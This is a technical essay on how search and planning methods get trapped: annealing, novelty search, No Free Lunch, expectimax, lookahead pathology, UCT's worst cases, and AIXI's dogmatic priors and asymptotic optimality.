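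In practice, people usually multiply the temperature by a constant slightly below 1 at each stage. This cools far too fast for Hajek's condition, so the guarantee no longer applies. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis report tests on splitting networks in two, where annealing did at most about 5 per cent better than the strongest traditional methods given the same computing time. On the travelling salesman problem, it beat repeated hill climbing that replaced two or three links of the tour at a time, but did consistently worse than the Lin–Kernighan method, which decides at each step how many links to replace.

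### Larger steps and populations

The Lin–Kernighan method shows the value of a flexible neighbourhood. Checking every possible change to many links would take too much computation, so the method builds a large change from promising smaller ones. It can therefore reach tours that no exchange of two or three links would reach, without scoring all the tours in between.

A search can also keep several candidates at once. *Local beam search* keeps k candidates, collects all their neighbours and continues from the best k of those. According to the Zurich slides, all k often end up on the same hill. *Genetic algorithms* add random changes and combine pairs of good candidates, and some recent systems use a language model to write the new candidates. In the 60-bit example, one parent might have the first ten copies right and another the last ten. Cutting both strings in the middle and joining the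 good halves solves the problem in one step. This works only if the halves of the string are meaningful parts of the solution, which depends on the encoding.

Many practical systems improve each member of a population by hill climbing. Sudholt (2018), in *Parametrization and Balancing Local and Global Search*, explains that too much climbing makes such a system find the same poor optima repeatedly, while the population loses its variety. No single setting for how often or how long to climb is good for every problem. On some problems he constructs, a small change in either makes an exponential difference to the system's running time.

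### When the score points the wrong way

Restarts, annealing and populations all still use the original score as a guide, which is sometimes a bad one. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call a problem *deceptive* if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm that follows the objective will not reach the goal in a reasonable time. Their example is a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when the wearer pulls, so the wearer has to push their fingers further in before they can get out.

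The three-bit example is deceptive on a small scale, since each 1 added to 000 lowers the score until the last one raises it. The problem gets much worse as strings get longer. If a 20-bit string loses a point for every 1 but the string of all 1s scores highest, steepest ascent reaches that string only if it starts there or at one of its 20 neighbours. Only 21 of the 1,048,576 possible starts succeed, so random restarts would need about 50,000 climbs on average.

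Lehman and Stanley tried dropping the objective. They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze, using sensors for nearby walls and the direction of the goal. In one arm, selection favoured networks whose robots finished a short straight-line distance from the goal, so a dead end near the goal was a local optimum. In the second arm, *novelty search*, selection favoured networks whose robots finished far from where earlier and current robots had finished. The goal played no part in the reward, and the program only checked whether a robot had reached it. A third arm chose parents at random.

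| Maze | Rewarding novelty | Rewarding progress | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not reported |

On the medium maze, rewarding novelty and rewarding progress both succeeded in every run, but novelty needed 18,274 evaluations on average and progress needed 56,334. On the hard maze, rewarding novelty failed in only one of 40 runs, while rewarding progress did no better than choosing at random. The paper first reports three successes for progress and later reports four, but the conclusion is the same with either number.

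Novelty search could not settle in a dead end, because once several robots had ended up there, ending there again earned little reward. Getting slightly further along an unexplored corridor earned more. These corridors led away from the goal at first, so the reward for closeness to the goal had discouraged robots from taking them.

Novelty search can fail when new behavior is too easy to find. When two outer walls were removed from a maze, a robot could always reach somewhere new by wandering across the empty space outside, and novelty search no longer had a statistically significant advantage over rewarding progress. Results also depend on what counts as new. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, so that quite different places could count as the same, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Recording 200 positions along the robot's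 path did no significant harm.

Lehman and Stanley conclude that objectives themselves are often the problem, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. They designed the hard maze so that straight-line distance to the goal would be misleading. A score based on distance along the corridors would not have had the same dead ends, but writing that score requires knowing the way through the maze, and nobody knows the route to a solution on an ambitious problem. Novelty search is useful when people can say which differences in behavior matter but not which of them lead to the goal.

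### What a guarantee costs

These methods usually can't prove that their answer is the best. Exhaustive search can, but it soon becomes impractical as the candidates get longer. At a billion candidates a second, it would check all 20-bit strings in about a millisecond, all 60-bit strings in about 37 years and all 100-bit strings in about 40 trillion years.

If scores are all that a search can learn about a problem, there is no cheaper guarantee, since any candidate it skips could be the best one. A cheaper proof has to use some further knowledge. *Branch and bound* uses knowledge about unfinished solutions, and for a travelling salesman's tour it works as follows:

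1. Divide the tours into groups, such as all those that begin with the same few towns in the same order.
2. For each group, calculate a length that none of its tours can beat. The simplest such bound is the length of the stretch already fixed.
3. Discard the group if its bound is no better than the best complete tour so far. Otherwise divide it again.

When no groups of tours remain, the best tour found is a global optimum. Suppose the best tour so far is 500 km long, and a partial tour with ten towns still to visit is already 510 km long. The ten towns can follow in 3,628,800 orders, and the search can rule out all of them with one comparison.

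How much this saves depends on how tight the bounds are. If they stay loose until the tours are almost complete, branch and bound has to examine nearly every tour, which takes exponential time. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves every case of such a problem in polynomial time. An interrupted run can still provide a tour and a limit on how much longer it is than the shortest. If the best tour found is 500 km long and no remaining group has a bound below 490 km, that tour is at most about 2 per cent longer than the shortest.

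### The No Free Lunch theorem

Branch and bound relies on a fact about tours, which is that adding a town never shortens one. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, asked how well a search can do without any such facts. Their theorem concerns a finite set X of candidates, a finite set Y of possible scores, and algorithms that never score a candidate twice and choose the next one using only the candidates and scores seen so far. It can be stated like this:

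> Any two such algorithms have the same average performance after m evaluations, where the average counts every function from X to Y equally. This holds for any m and any performance measure that depends only on the m scores found.

There are |Y| to the power |X| such functions. Picking one at random is the same as drawing each candidate's score independently, so the scores already seen carry no information about the others, and no rule for using them can help. With two-bit strings and scores of 0 or 1, there are 16 functions. Any algorithm that scores two different strings finds a 1 on 12 of them, whichever strings it picks.

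Wolpert and Macready conclude that hill climbing is no better at finding a maximum, on average, than an algorithm that always moves downhill, if both jump to a new candidate when they run out of neighbours. Their theorem measures performance by the number of evaluations, not computing time, and it doesn't cover branch and bound, which uses information about partial solutions.

The usual reply is that nobody needs to optimise all functions, since nearly all of them are noise. With 20-bit strings and 1,024 possible scores, most functions have no description much shorter than a complete table of scores, which takes about ten million bits. For this reason, Sudholt considers the theorem's setting far too general to be relevant. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) proposes treating the objective as the output of a randomly chosen computer program, which gives much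 more weight to functions with a pattern. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that when the candidates are real numbers, no such theorem holds except in a few extreme cases.

Igel and Toussaint make the reply precise. For a restricted set of equally likely functions, all algorithms tie if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*, meaning that for every function in the set, the set also contains every function made by shuffling its scores among the candidates. Because the scores are shuffled regardless of which candidates are neighbours, a set that excludes functions with the steepest possible jumps between neighbours, or those with the greatest possible number of local optima, is not closed. Almost any realistic problem excludes both kinds of function.

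Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, accepts that real problems are not uniformly distributed and says he never claimed they were. He uses the uniform average as a mathematical tool. He objects that knowing that problems have structure is not enough to choose an algorithm. An algorithm that does better than another on some distributions of problems does correspondingly worse on the rest, so the choice has to depend on the kind of structure the problem has. Igel and Toussaint's result is compatible with this, since it shows that some algorithm must have an advantage on realistic problems but does not show that hill climbing has it.

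The structure that matters for hill climbing is the tendency of neighbours to have similar scores, which researchers can measure. When Li and Zhang shuffled the scores of the bacterial gene, the same operation as in Igel and Toussaint's condition, the landscape became far more rugged.

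## Can an exhaustive expectimax search get trapped?

An exact expectimax search cannot get stuck at a local optimum, because it finds the best policy for its model, horizon and utility (the quantity the agent should maximise). But it needs far more computation than most real problems allow, so practical planners cut the search short or sample parts of it, and these shortcuts create new ways to get trapped.

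### The recursion and a worked tree

Expectimax works out the value of a situation from the values of the situations that could follow. Let h be the agent's history, meaning everything it has done and observed so far, and let Vₙ(h) be the highest expected total reward it can get in the next n steps. Then:

- V₀(h) = 0.
- Vₙ(h) is the maximum, over all actions a, of Σ P(o | h, a) × [r(o) + Vₙ₋₁(hao)], where the sum runs over all possible observations o.

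Here P(o | h, a) is the probability of observing o after taking action a, according to the agent's model. r(o) is the reward that comes with that observation, and hao is the history h with a and o added.

Suppose action A gives a reward of 3 now and 1 at the next step, while action B gives 0 now and either 10 or 2 at the next step, with equal probability.

| Action | Reward now | Expected reward at next step | Value one step ahead | Value two steps ahead |
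|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 0 | (10 + 2)/2 = 6 | 0 | 6 |

A search that looks one step ahead picks A, and one that looks two steps ahead picks B.

The recursion uses histories because an agent can act only on what it has observed. Suppose it can take a guaranteed reward of 6 or go on to a fork where one road has a reward of 10 and the other has nothing, and it can't tell which is which. A program that solved the two cases separately and averaged the results would take the right road both times and value the fork at 10. But the agent doesn't know which road is right, so the fork is worth only 5, less than the guaranteed 6. The slides from Zurich University of Applied Sciences and Arts call this mistake "averaging over clairvoyance". They note that GIB, a strong bridge program of the late 1990s, approximated the method by sampling 100 possible deals of the cards.

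### Why exact expectimax has no local optima

The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. With no steps left, every policy is worth 0. Suppose that no policy can get more than Vₙ₋₁ in n − 1 steps. Any n-step policy starts with some action a, and after each observation o it has n − 1 steps left, in which it gets at most Vₙ₋₁(hao). The policy is therefore worth at most the sum for action a in the recursion. Vₙ(h) is the largest of these sums, so no n-step policy is worth more.

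With ten actions, ten observations and ten steps, a policy has to specify an action for each of 1 + 10 + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111 possible observation histories, so the search covers 10 to the power 1,111,111,111 policies. Expectimax can solve each branch separately and combine the answers, without listing every policy, because the best way to continue after one observation doesn't depend on what the agent would have done after a different one.

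Exhaustive expectimax is guaranteed to find the optimal policy only if the inputs to its recursion are accurate. If its model of the environment is wrong, it finds the best policy for that model, which may not be the best policy for the real environment.

### Improving a policy one state at a time

In some decision problems even hill climbing reaches the global optimum. A *Markov decision process* is a problem in which the rewards and the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, so a policy needs just one action for each state. If there are finitely many states and actions, and the agent knows all the rewards and probabilities, it can use *policy iteration*, which Ronald Howard introduced in 1960:

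1. Start with any policy and compute its value from every state. Later rewards usually count for less, with each step of delay multiplying them by a discount factor below 1.
2. In each state, check whether another action, followed by the current policy from then on, would be worth more. If so, switch to the best such action.
3. Repeat until no state has a better action.

When this stops, the policy is the best one possible. Departing from it for one step gains nothing, because step 2 would have found any such improvement. Departing for two steps gains nothing either, because the second step is no better than returning to the policy after the first, which would be a one-step departure. The same argument extends to any finite number of steps. Discounting makes rewards in the far future negligible, so even a permanent departure gains nothing.

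Similar reasoning shows that the switches in step 2 never lower the value of any state. Each round therefore produces a better policy, so the procedure, like hill climbing in any finite space, must eventually stop, though it may take many rounds.

Policy iteration avoids traps because it evaluates every state, including those the current policy never visits. Suppose an agent can stop and collect a reward of 1, or continue to a second state where "left" gives a reward of 0 and "right" gives 10. The policy of stopping at the start and going left in the second state is worth 1 from the start. Changing only the first choice lowers this to 0, and changing only the second leaves it at 1, so a hill climber that scored policies only from the start would be stuck. Policy iteration finds that "right" is better in the second state and switches to it. In the next round, continuing is worth nearly 10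 if the discount is small, so policy iteration changes the first choice too.

### What the search costs

With A actions, S possible observations and N steps, the expectimax tree has (A × S)ᴺ complete branches, each N steps long. Working through them directly takes about N × Sᴺ × Aᴺ operations. For ten actions, ten observations and ten steps, that is 10 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁰ = 10²¹ operations, which would take about 32,000 years at a billion operations a second. Looking one step further would take about 3.5 million years.

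A program can save work when many histories lead to the same state, because it only has to compute each state's value once. In a known decision process with 1,000 states and ten actions, each step of lookahead takes about ten million operations, so ten steps take about a hundred million. But chess has far too many positions for this, and an agent that has to treat its whole history as the state never reaches the same state twice.

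In games against an opponent, *alpha-beta pruning* shortens a minimax search without changing its result by skipping moves that cannot affect it. With the best possible move ordering, it roughly doubles the depth a program can reach in the same time. The Zurich slides describe a chess program that examines 10,000 positions a second for 100 seconds. With about 35 legal moves in each position, this is enough to look eight *plies* ahead, where a ply is a move by one side.

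Chance makes pruning much less effective. Backgammon has 21 distinct rolls of two dice and about 20 legal moves for each, so a search that covers four moves and the three rolls between them must consider about 1.5 billion positions. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from 1992, played at roughly world-champion level while looking only two moves ahead. It used a neural network, trained by playing against itself, to evaluate the positions where the search stopped. Beal, in a thesis that discusses minimax search, describes computation time as a limit on every game-playing program, including IBM's Deep Blue, which used hundreds of special-purpose chips to play chess at world-championship level.

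### The horizon effect

Chess programs have traditionally estimated the value of an unfinished game by adding up points for the pieces, such as 9 for a queen. The Zurich slides show two positions that differ only in where one rook stands. In both, Black is ahead by a knight and two pawns, which should be enough to win. But in one, White is about to capture Black's queen, a threat that the piece count doesn't reflect.

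Such estimates lead to the *horizon effect*, in which a program delays an unavoidable loss until it falls beyond its search depth, then scores the position as if the loss would never happen. Suppose a program looks six half-moves ahead and is certain to lose a bishop, worth 3 points, on the fourth. It can delay this by two half-moves each time it gives up a pawn, worth 1 point, because the opponent must use a move to take the pawn. One sacrifice moves the bishop's loss to the sixth half-move, still within the search, for a total loss of 4. Two sacrifices move it to the eighth, and the program counts a loss of only 2. It therefore gives up both pawns and then loses the bishop as well, for a total of 5 points instead of 3.

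A common remedy is *quiescence search*, which continues past the depth limit while a capture or another sharp change is pending. It would find the loss of the bishop if the capture were available where the normal search stops, but it can still miss a loss that the opponent must first prepare with a quiet move.

Looking further ahead doesn't always lead to a better choice, even when every reward within the horizon is exact. Suppose that in the A/B example a third step gives a reward of −5 after B and 0 after A. Over three steps, A is worth 4 and B is worth 1, so A is the better choice. A one-step search picks A, even though it ignores the later two steps. A two-step search picks B, and a three-step search picks A again.

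Expectimax also needs more accurate estimates than minimax does. Minimax only compares estimates, so its choice stays the same as long as they put the positions in the right order. Expectimax averages them, so their sizes matter too. If the program estimated B's better outcome at 5 instead of 10, the order would still be right, with A's total of 4 between B's outcomes of 2 and 5. But B's average would fall to 3.5, and the program would wrongly choose A.

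### When deeper search makes play worse

In some games, searching deeper makes decisions steadily worse, which is called *lookahead pathology*. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, demonstrated it in a game invented by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The board is a grid of squares, each randomly marked 1 or 0. One player cuts the board in half vertically and discards one half, then the other player does the same horizontally, and they take turns until one square remains. Whoever moved last wins if that square is a 1 and loses if it is a 0.

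A natural way to evaluate a board is to count its 1s. Nau calculated how often a minimax search using this count would pick the winning move when one of two available moves won and the other lost. Fifteen moves from the end, a search one move deep was right 58.8 per cent of the time. This fell to 55.5 per cent at a depth of seven moves and to 50.1 per cent at thirteen, about the same as chance. At fourteen moves the search could identify the winner exactly, so it was always right.

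The count of 1s is more reliable near the end of the game, so deeper searches used better estimates and still did worse. The problem comes from combining the estimates. Suppose a program labels each position as won or lost for one player, Max, and each label independently has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. When Max has two moves and both lose, the search wrongly concludes that he is winning if at least one label is wrong, which happens 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent of the time.

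One move earlier, it is the opponent's turn. If both of the opponent's options lead to lost positions of this kind, the search misjudges the position only when it gets both wrong, which happens 0.19² or about 3.6 per cent of the time. If one option instead leads to a position where only one of Max's moves wins, the error rate is about 17 per cent. An initial error rate of 10 per cent can therefore fall or rise over two moves. It falls when a position's options tend to have the same outcome, because a mistake about one then rarely matters.

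In Pearl's game, the two halves of a board are independent, so the strength of one position doesn't indicate the strength of the one beside it. Nau changed this by giving each move in the game tree a random value of +1 or −1 and marking a final square 1 if the values of the moves leading to it added up to more than zero. Positions close together in the tree now had related strengths, and the pathology disappeared. Fourteen moves from the end, the search was right 87.7 per cent of the time at a depth of one move and 98.1 per cent at a depth of twelve. Nau suggested that chess and checkers behave more like this version, because a single move usually changes a position only slightly.

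Later work found the problem in some real games. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) found that looking ahead was sometimes harmful in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the eight-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022), the 2010 study found this pathology strongest in games with many moves per position, little similarity between neighbouring positions, and an evaluation with only a few possible values.

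Pathology can occur without an opponent. Bulitko (2003), in *Lookahead Pathologies for Single Agent Search*, showed that deeper lookahead could lower the chance of choosing the best action even with estimates that never overstate the remaining cost. Researchers disagree about which estimates prevent this. *Thinking Too Much*, a paper on route-finding, describes one study in which estimates that never overstate the cost prevented pathology in small artificial trees, and another in which pessimistic estimates prevented it in the eight-puzzle. It argues that neither result carries over well to route-finding, where pathology is a practical problem.

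### Shallow traps in Monte Carlo tree search

*Monte Carlo tree search* explores promising parts of the tree in more depth than the rest. Its best-known version, UCT (Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees), repeats the following steps:

1. Start at the current position and move down the tree, each time choosing the action with the highest value of X + c√(ln p / n). Here X is the average result of that action so far, n is the number of times the search has tried it, p is the number of visits to the position, and c is a constant that controls exploration.
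2. On reaching a new position, estimate its value, either by playing random moves to the end of the game or by using an evaluation function.
3. Add the position to the tree and update the averages along the path that led to it.

When time runs out, the program plays the action with the highest average. An action's bonus term grows while the search is exploring other actions, so the search eventually returns to every action. Given unlimited time, the averages converge to the exact minimax values. But as with simulated annealing, this guarantee is little help in predicting what the search will find in a realistic time.

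*On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) tried to explain why UCT was then so successful at Go but not at chess. It studied *shallow traps*, moves that give the opponent a short forced win. A trap's level is the depth of that winning strategy, so a minimax search of depth k + 1 is sure to find a level-k trap. In 200 grandmaster games, about 12 per cent of the positions examined after 47 half-moves contained a shallow trap. Such traps are very unlikely in Go, where players win by controlling territory across the board and a game rarely ends abruptly.

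The researchers then gave UCT about as much search as minimax needed to find each trap. On a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win), a move into a trap should score close to −1. The table shows the results for four positions.

| Level of trap | UCT's score for its preferred move | UCT's score for the trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
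| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

UCT ranked the trap move lower every time, but at levels 5 and 7 the difference was tiny. More search didn't reliably help. When UCT started inside the trap with ten times as much search as minimax needed, its estimate for the level-3 trap quickly approached −1, but those for deeper traps generally stayed above −0.15. In some runs it found the level-7 trap, after about five times minimax's effort. With a level-7 trap, nearly 95 per cent of UCT's iterations went deeper than the forced win, so much of the extra search went into lines too long to matter.

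These experiments used UCT without a trained neural network. DeepMind's AlphaZero later played chess at a superhuman level with a related search guided by a network, so shallow traps don't rule out strong play. A good network can direct the search towards the opponent's winning reply, which plain sampling may neglect.

### The worst case for UCT

UCT can also take an extremely long time to find the best outcome in some decision problems. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) describes one in which the agent faces up to D decisions in a row, each between stopping and going on. If D is 32, stopping at the first decision earns a reward of 31/32, stopping at the second earns 30/32, and so on down to 0 at the last. Going on every time earns 1. The reward for stopping therefore falls with each step toward the best outcome, much as the score of the deceptive 20-bit string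 fell with each added 1 until the last.

Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, repaired an oversight in the original proof. Their argument for UCT runs as follows:

1. Until the search finds the reward of 1, going on has an average result at least 1/D below that of stopping. It can be chosen only if its exploration bonus makes up the difference.
2. Let m be the number of visits to one position on the best path and M the number of visits to the position before it. With the constant they use for UCT, the bonus is large enough only if √(2 ln M / m) ≥ 1/D, which means that M ≥ exp(m/(2D²)).
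3. Each position on the path must also have at least twice as many visits as the next one. With D = 32, the position 14 steps down the path must therefore have at least 2¹⁷ = 131,072 visits by the time the search first finds the reward.
4. By step 2, the position before it needs at least exp(131,072/2,048) = e⁶⁴ visits, or about 6 × 10²⁷. There are still 13 positions to go before the start of the chain, and each needs exponentially more visits than the one after it.

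An exhaustive search of a full tree with two actions at each of 32 steps would check about 4.3 billion endings, which an ordinary computer can easily do.

Orseau and Munos derived a similar bound for the selection rule used in AlphaGo and AlphaZero, assuming the neural network rates both actions equally. With D = 32 and a typical setting of the exploration constant, their formula gives at least 2^524,288 attempts. A network that had learned to favour going on would break that assumption. The bounds also don't apply to a search that records which endings it has visited and never returns to them, unless the chain is changed so that its branches never end.

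Coquelin and Munos attribute the problem to over-optimism. The formula treats a branch's average result as though it came from repeated independent samples, but the search keeps changing which parts of the branch it samples, so the supposed upper bound can be far below the branch's true value. They propose a larger bonus that avoids this, but its worst-case bound still grows exponentially with depth. Another of their methods discards branches sooner by assuming that outcomes within a branch have similar values, which is close to the property that removed the pathology in Nau's game.

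*Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) points out that worst-case results like this don't explain UCT's success at Go, where programs have time for only a limited number of iterations.

### When more exploration makes UCT worse

More exploration would help on Coquelin and Munos's chain, but it can hurt elsewhere. Nguyen and Ramanujan built artificial two-player games where they could set the *critical rate*, the probability that a move other than the designated best one gives up a winning position. At a rate of 1, a player in a winning position always has exactly one winning move.

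Consider such a game with two moves per position, where the first player can win. The winning move and the losing move lead to different parts of the tree, and the difference between those parts fades with depth if the program only counts winning positions:

| Half-moves from the start | Winning positions after the right move | Winning positions after the wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
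| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 6 | 68.75% | 65.6% |

Minimax would still distinguish the two moves if it knew the true value of every position, because it takes the best or worst option at each turn, whereas UCT averages them. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that if the exploration constant is high enough to make UCT search all branches evenly, more search eventually makes its choice close to random, even when it evaluates every position perfectly.

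The constant in the proof is extremely high, but their experiments found the same effect at much lower values. They ran UCT on 500 games for each combination of settings, with between 10 and 100,000 iterations per decision, using evaluations modelled on those of the chess program Stockfish. At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse decisions whatever the other settings were. At 0.9, this happened mainly in games with many moves per position and when UCT explored more evenly. At 0.5, it almost never happened. Minimax with these imperfect evaluations also got worse as it searched deeper, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above.

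Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated the critical rate in real chess positions with deep Stockfish searches, and found it above 0.9 in about 40 to 50 per cent of them. Chess therefore contains many positions where most moves are mistakes. But the critical rate in chess varies from one position to another, whereas it was constant in the artificial games, and they left open whether UCT gets worse with more search in real applications. They recommend that users measure the quality of UCT's decisions at several search budgets before relying on a larger budget.

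## What traps an expectimax agent that must learn how its world works?

Expectimax finds the best policy for its model, so an agent with a wrong model can repeat the same mistake forever. In the A/B example, A is worth 4 over two steps and B is worth 6, because B leads to a reward of 10 or 2 with equal probability. Suppose an agent is certain that the chance of getting 10 is only 0.1. It values B at 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so it takes A every time. A's rewards carry no information about B, so the agent never observes anything that contradicts its model, and it earns an average of 2 points less per round than it would by taking B.

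The better action was only one step away, but the search rejected it because of bad information, so this isn't a local optimum in the hill-climbing sense.

An agent that is unsure can do better. An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it gives to possible worlds before it has seen any evidence. Suppose the prior gives a probability of 0.1 to a world where B always leads to 10, and 0.9 to a world where B always leads to 2. In a single round, B is again worth only 2.8. But trying B once would show which world is the real one, and the agent could use that knowledge in every later round. Over n rounds:

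- Always taking A earns 4n.
- Trying B first earns 10n with probability 0.1, and 2 + 4(n − 1) with probability 0.9. The average is 4.6n − 1.8.

Trying B is therefore better if there are more than three rounds. *Exploration* means taking an action for what the agent will learn from it as well as for its expected reward. Expectimax explores without a special rule because later choices in its tree depend on what the agent has observed by then.

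How much the agent explores depends on its prior and on how much it values future rewards. If the prior gives the good world a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1, trying B is worthwhile only over more than 33 rounds. If each round also counts for 10 per cent less than the one before, the entire future counts for only as much as ten undiscounted rounds. The agent then never tries B, even if B would have led to 10 every time.

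### AIXI

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an idealised agent that runs expectimax over all computable worlds, those a computer program could simulate. Its model is a weighted mixture of these worlds, ξ = Σ w(ν)ν, where w(ν) is the prior weight of world ν. The usual weight is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler worlds start with more weight. After each observation, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the worlds that gave that observation a higher probability.

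No program can run AIXI exactly, but researchers use it to study what a learning agent could achieve with unlimited computing power for expectimax. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable worlds with these weights. Another agent may still do better in a particular world.

A prior is *universal* if it gives every computable world some positive weight. Such a prior is enough for pure prediction. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so it can correct its mistakes, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI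 learns the true value of its own policy while following it, but in general doesn't learn the value of actions it never tries.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter showed how to construct a universal prior that makes AIXI follow any given computable policy π, however bad. They called it a *dogmatic prior*.

Their construction adds a punishing world ν to the ordinary mixture ξ. As long as the agent follows π, ν produces the same observations and rewards as ξ, with the same probabilities. After the first departure from π, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. The new mixture is ½ν + (ε/2)ξ, where ε is a small positive number. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is a weighted average of future rewards, so it also lies between 0 and 1. The argument has four steps:

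1. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. If ε is 0.01, they are about 99 per cent and 1 per cent.
2. While the agent follows π, both parts give the same probability to everything it observes. Bayes' rule therefore never changes the weights, however long the agent lives.
3. Departing from π is worth 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ. On average it is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.
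4. Continuing with π is worth the same in both parts. If that value is above ε, continuing is the only optimal action.

With ε at 0.01, the agent will follow π as long as it expects an average future reward above 0.01. Departing from π can be worthwhile only when the agent expects less than that, because it then has very little reward to lose.

The prior is still universal, since ξ contains every computable world. Yet an AIXI agent with such a prior can stay forever at one of many slot machines, as long as that machine pays something. On a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, it can follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, and so collect less reward than an agent that guesses at random.

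This result also undermined the known arguments for AIXI's optimality. Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average reward over all computable worlds, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same prior as the measure. Leike and Hutter proved that if the priors differ, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. But every policy is Pareto optimal, because for any policy and any rival, there is a computable world where, once the two choose different actions, the policy gets a reward of 1 forever and the rival gets 0.

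### Would a natural prior do this?

The theorem proves that some universal priors trap AIXI, but leaves open whether the priors people would naturally choose do too. Leike and Hutter call the languages behind their examples unnatural.

But "unnatural" is hard to turn into a rule. Markus Müller looked for a natural choice by considering how easily different universal machines simulate one another, but the distribution he needed does not exist. Another idea is to accept a language only if short programs can translate between it and some reference language. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to the choice of reference language. Judging by their figures, the rule might not exclude dogmatic priors anyway. When ε is 0.01, translating in one direction takes at most 7 extra bits. Translating in the other direction takes a constant number of extra bits plus the length of a description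 of π and ε, which is short if π is a simple policy such as doing nothing.

The trap also has exceptions. An agent that cares only about the next reward does learn to predict sequences, because a threat of later punishment doesn't affect it. In Markov decision processes where an agent can get from any state to any other, a Bayesian agent becomes optimal in the long run if it keeps looking further ahead over time.

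An agent can stop exploring even if its prior is not dogmatic. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent's prior assigns a 50 per cent chance to this time never coming and spreads the remaining probability over all possible times, with more on early ones. The discount factor is 0.9.

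At the start, trying the uncertain action once and returning to the safe one if it fails is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries the uncertain action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that this action will never pay is then 102/103, and another try is worth at most 0.456. The agent therefore settles for the safe action for good, and never finds out if the uncertain action starts paying at step 1,000.

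This prior isn't perverse, and giving up may well be the right decision. Whether the agent is "trapped" depends on whether it should do well on average over its prior or eventually do well in whatever world it is in.

### Asymptotic optimality

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) makes the second standard precise. Let V\* be the highest value any policy could obtain from the agent's current position in the true world, and let V be the value of the agent's own policy from there.

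- An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if V\* − V tends to zero over time in every world of a given class.
- It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of V\* − V over all steps so far tends to zero. Such an agent may make serious mistakes forever, as long as they take up a shrinking share of its time.

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI meets the weak standard for all computable worlds. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. He showed that AIXI eventually stops exploring, and that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior can meet the standard.

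Lattimore and Hutter then considered other agents. For any computable way of discounting the future, they proved that no deterministic agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable worlds. The proof constructs two worlds:

1. In the first world, "up" always pays ½ and "down" always pays 0. An agent that becomes optimal there must eventually stop taking "down" many times in a row.
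2. The second world is identical at first. After the agent has stopped making long runs of "down", however, one sufficiently long run would unlock a reward of 1 for every later "down".
3. The agent never makes such a run, so it sees exactly the same rewards in both worlds and behaves in the same way.
4. In the second world it gets at most ½ forever, although a policy worth at least ¾ is always available.

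They also found the weak standard hard to meet. No computable deterministic policy can meet it, because a computable world can calculate the policy's next action and reward only the other one. An uncomputable agent can meet it under geometric discounting, where each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, but no agent can meet it under one form of discounting that makes agents look further ahead as they age.

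The argument about "up" and "down" need not apply to agents that choose some of their actions at random, because they can keep a small and shrinking chance of making a long run. An agent that uses *Thompson sampling* draws one world from its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that world for a while, and then draws again. The true world's probability never falls to zero, so the agent keeps drawing that world and testing the best policy for it. This agent meets the weak standard. Another agent, Inq, explores more often when it expects to learn more, and it meets the strong standard under geometric discounting. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding this kind of exploration to AIXI to remedy bad priors.

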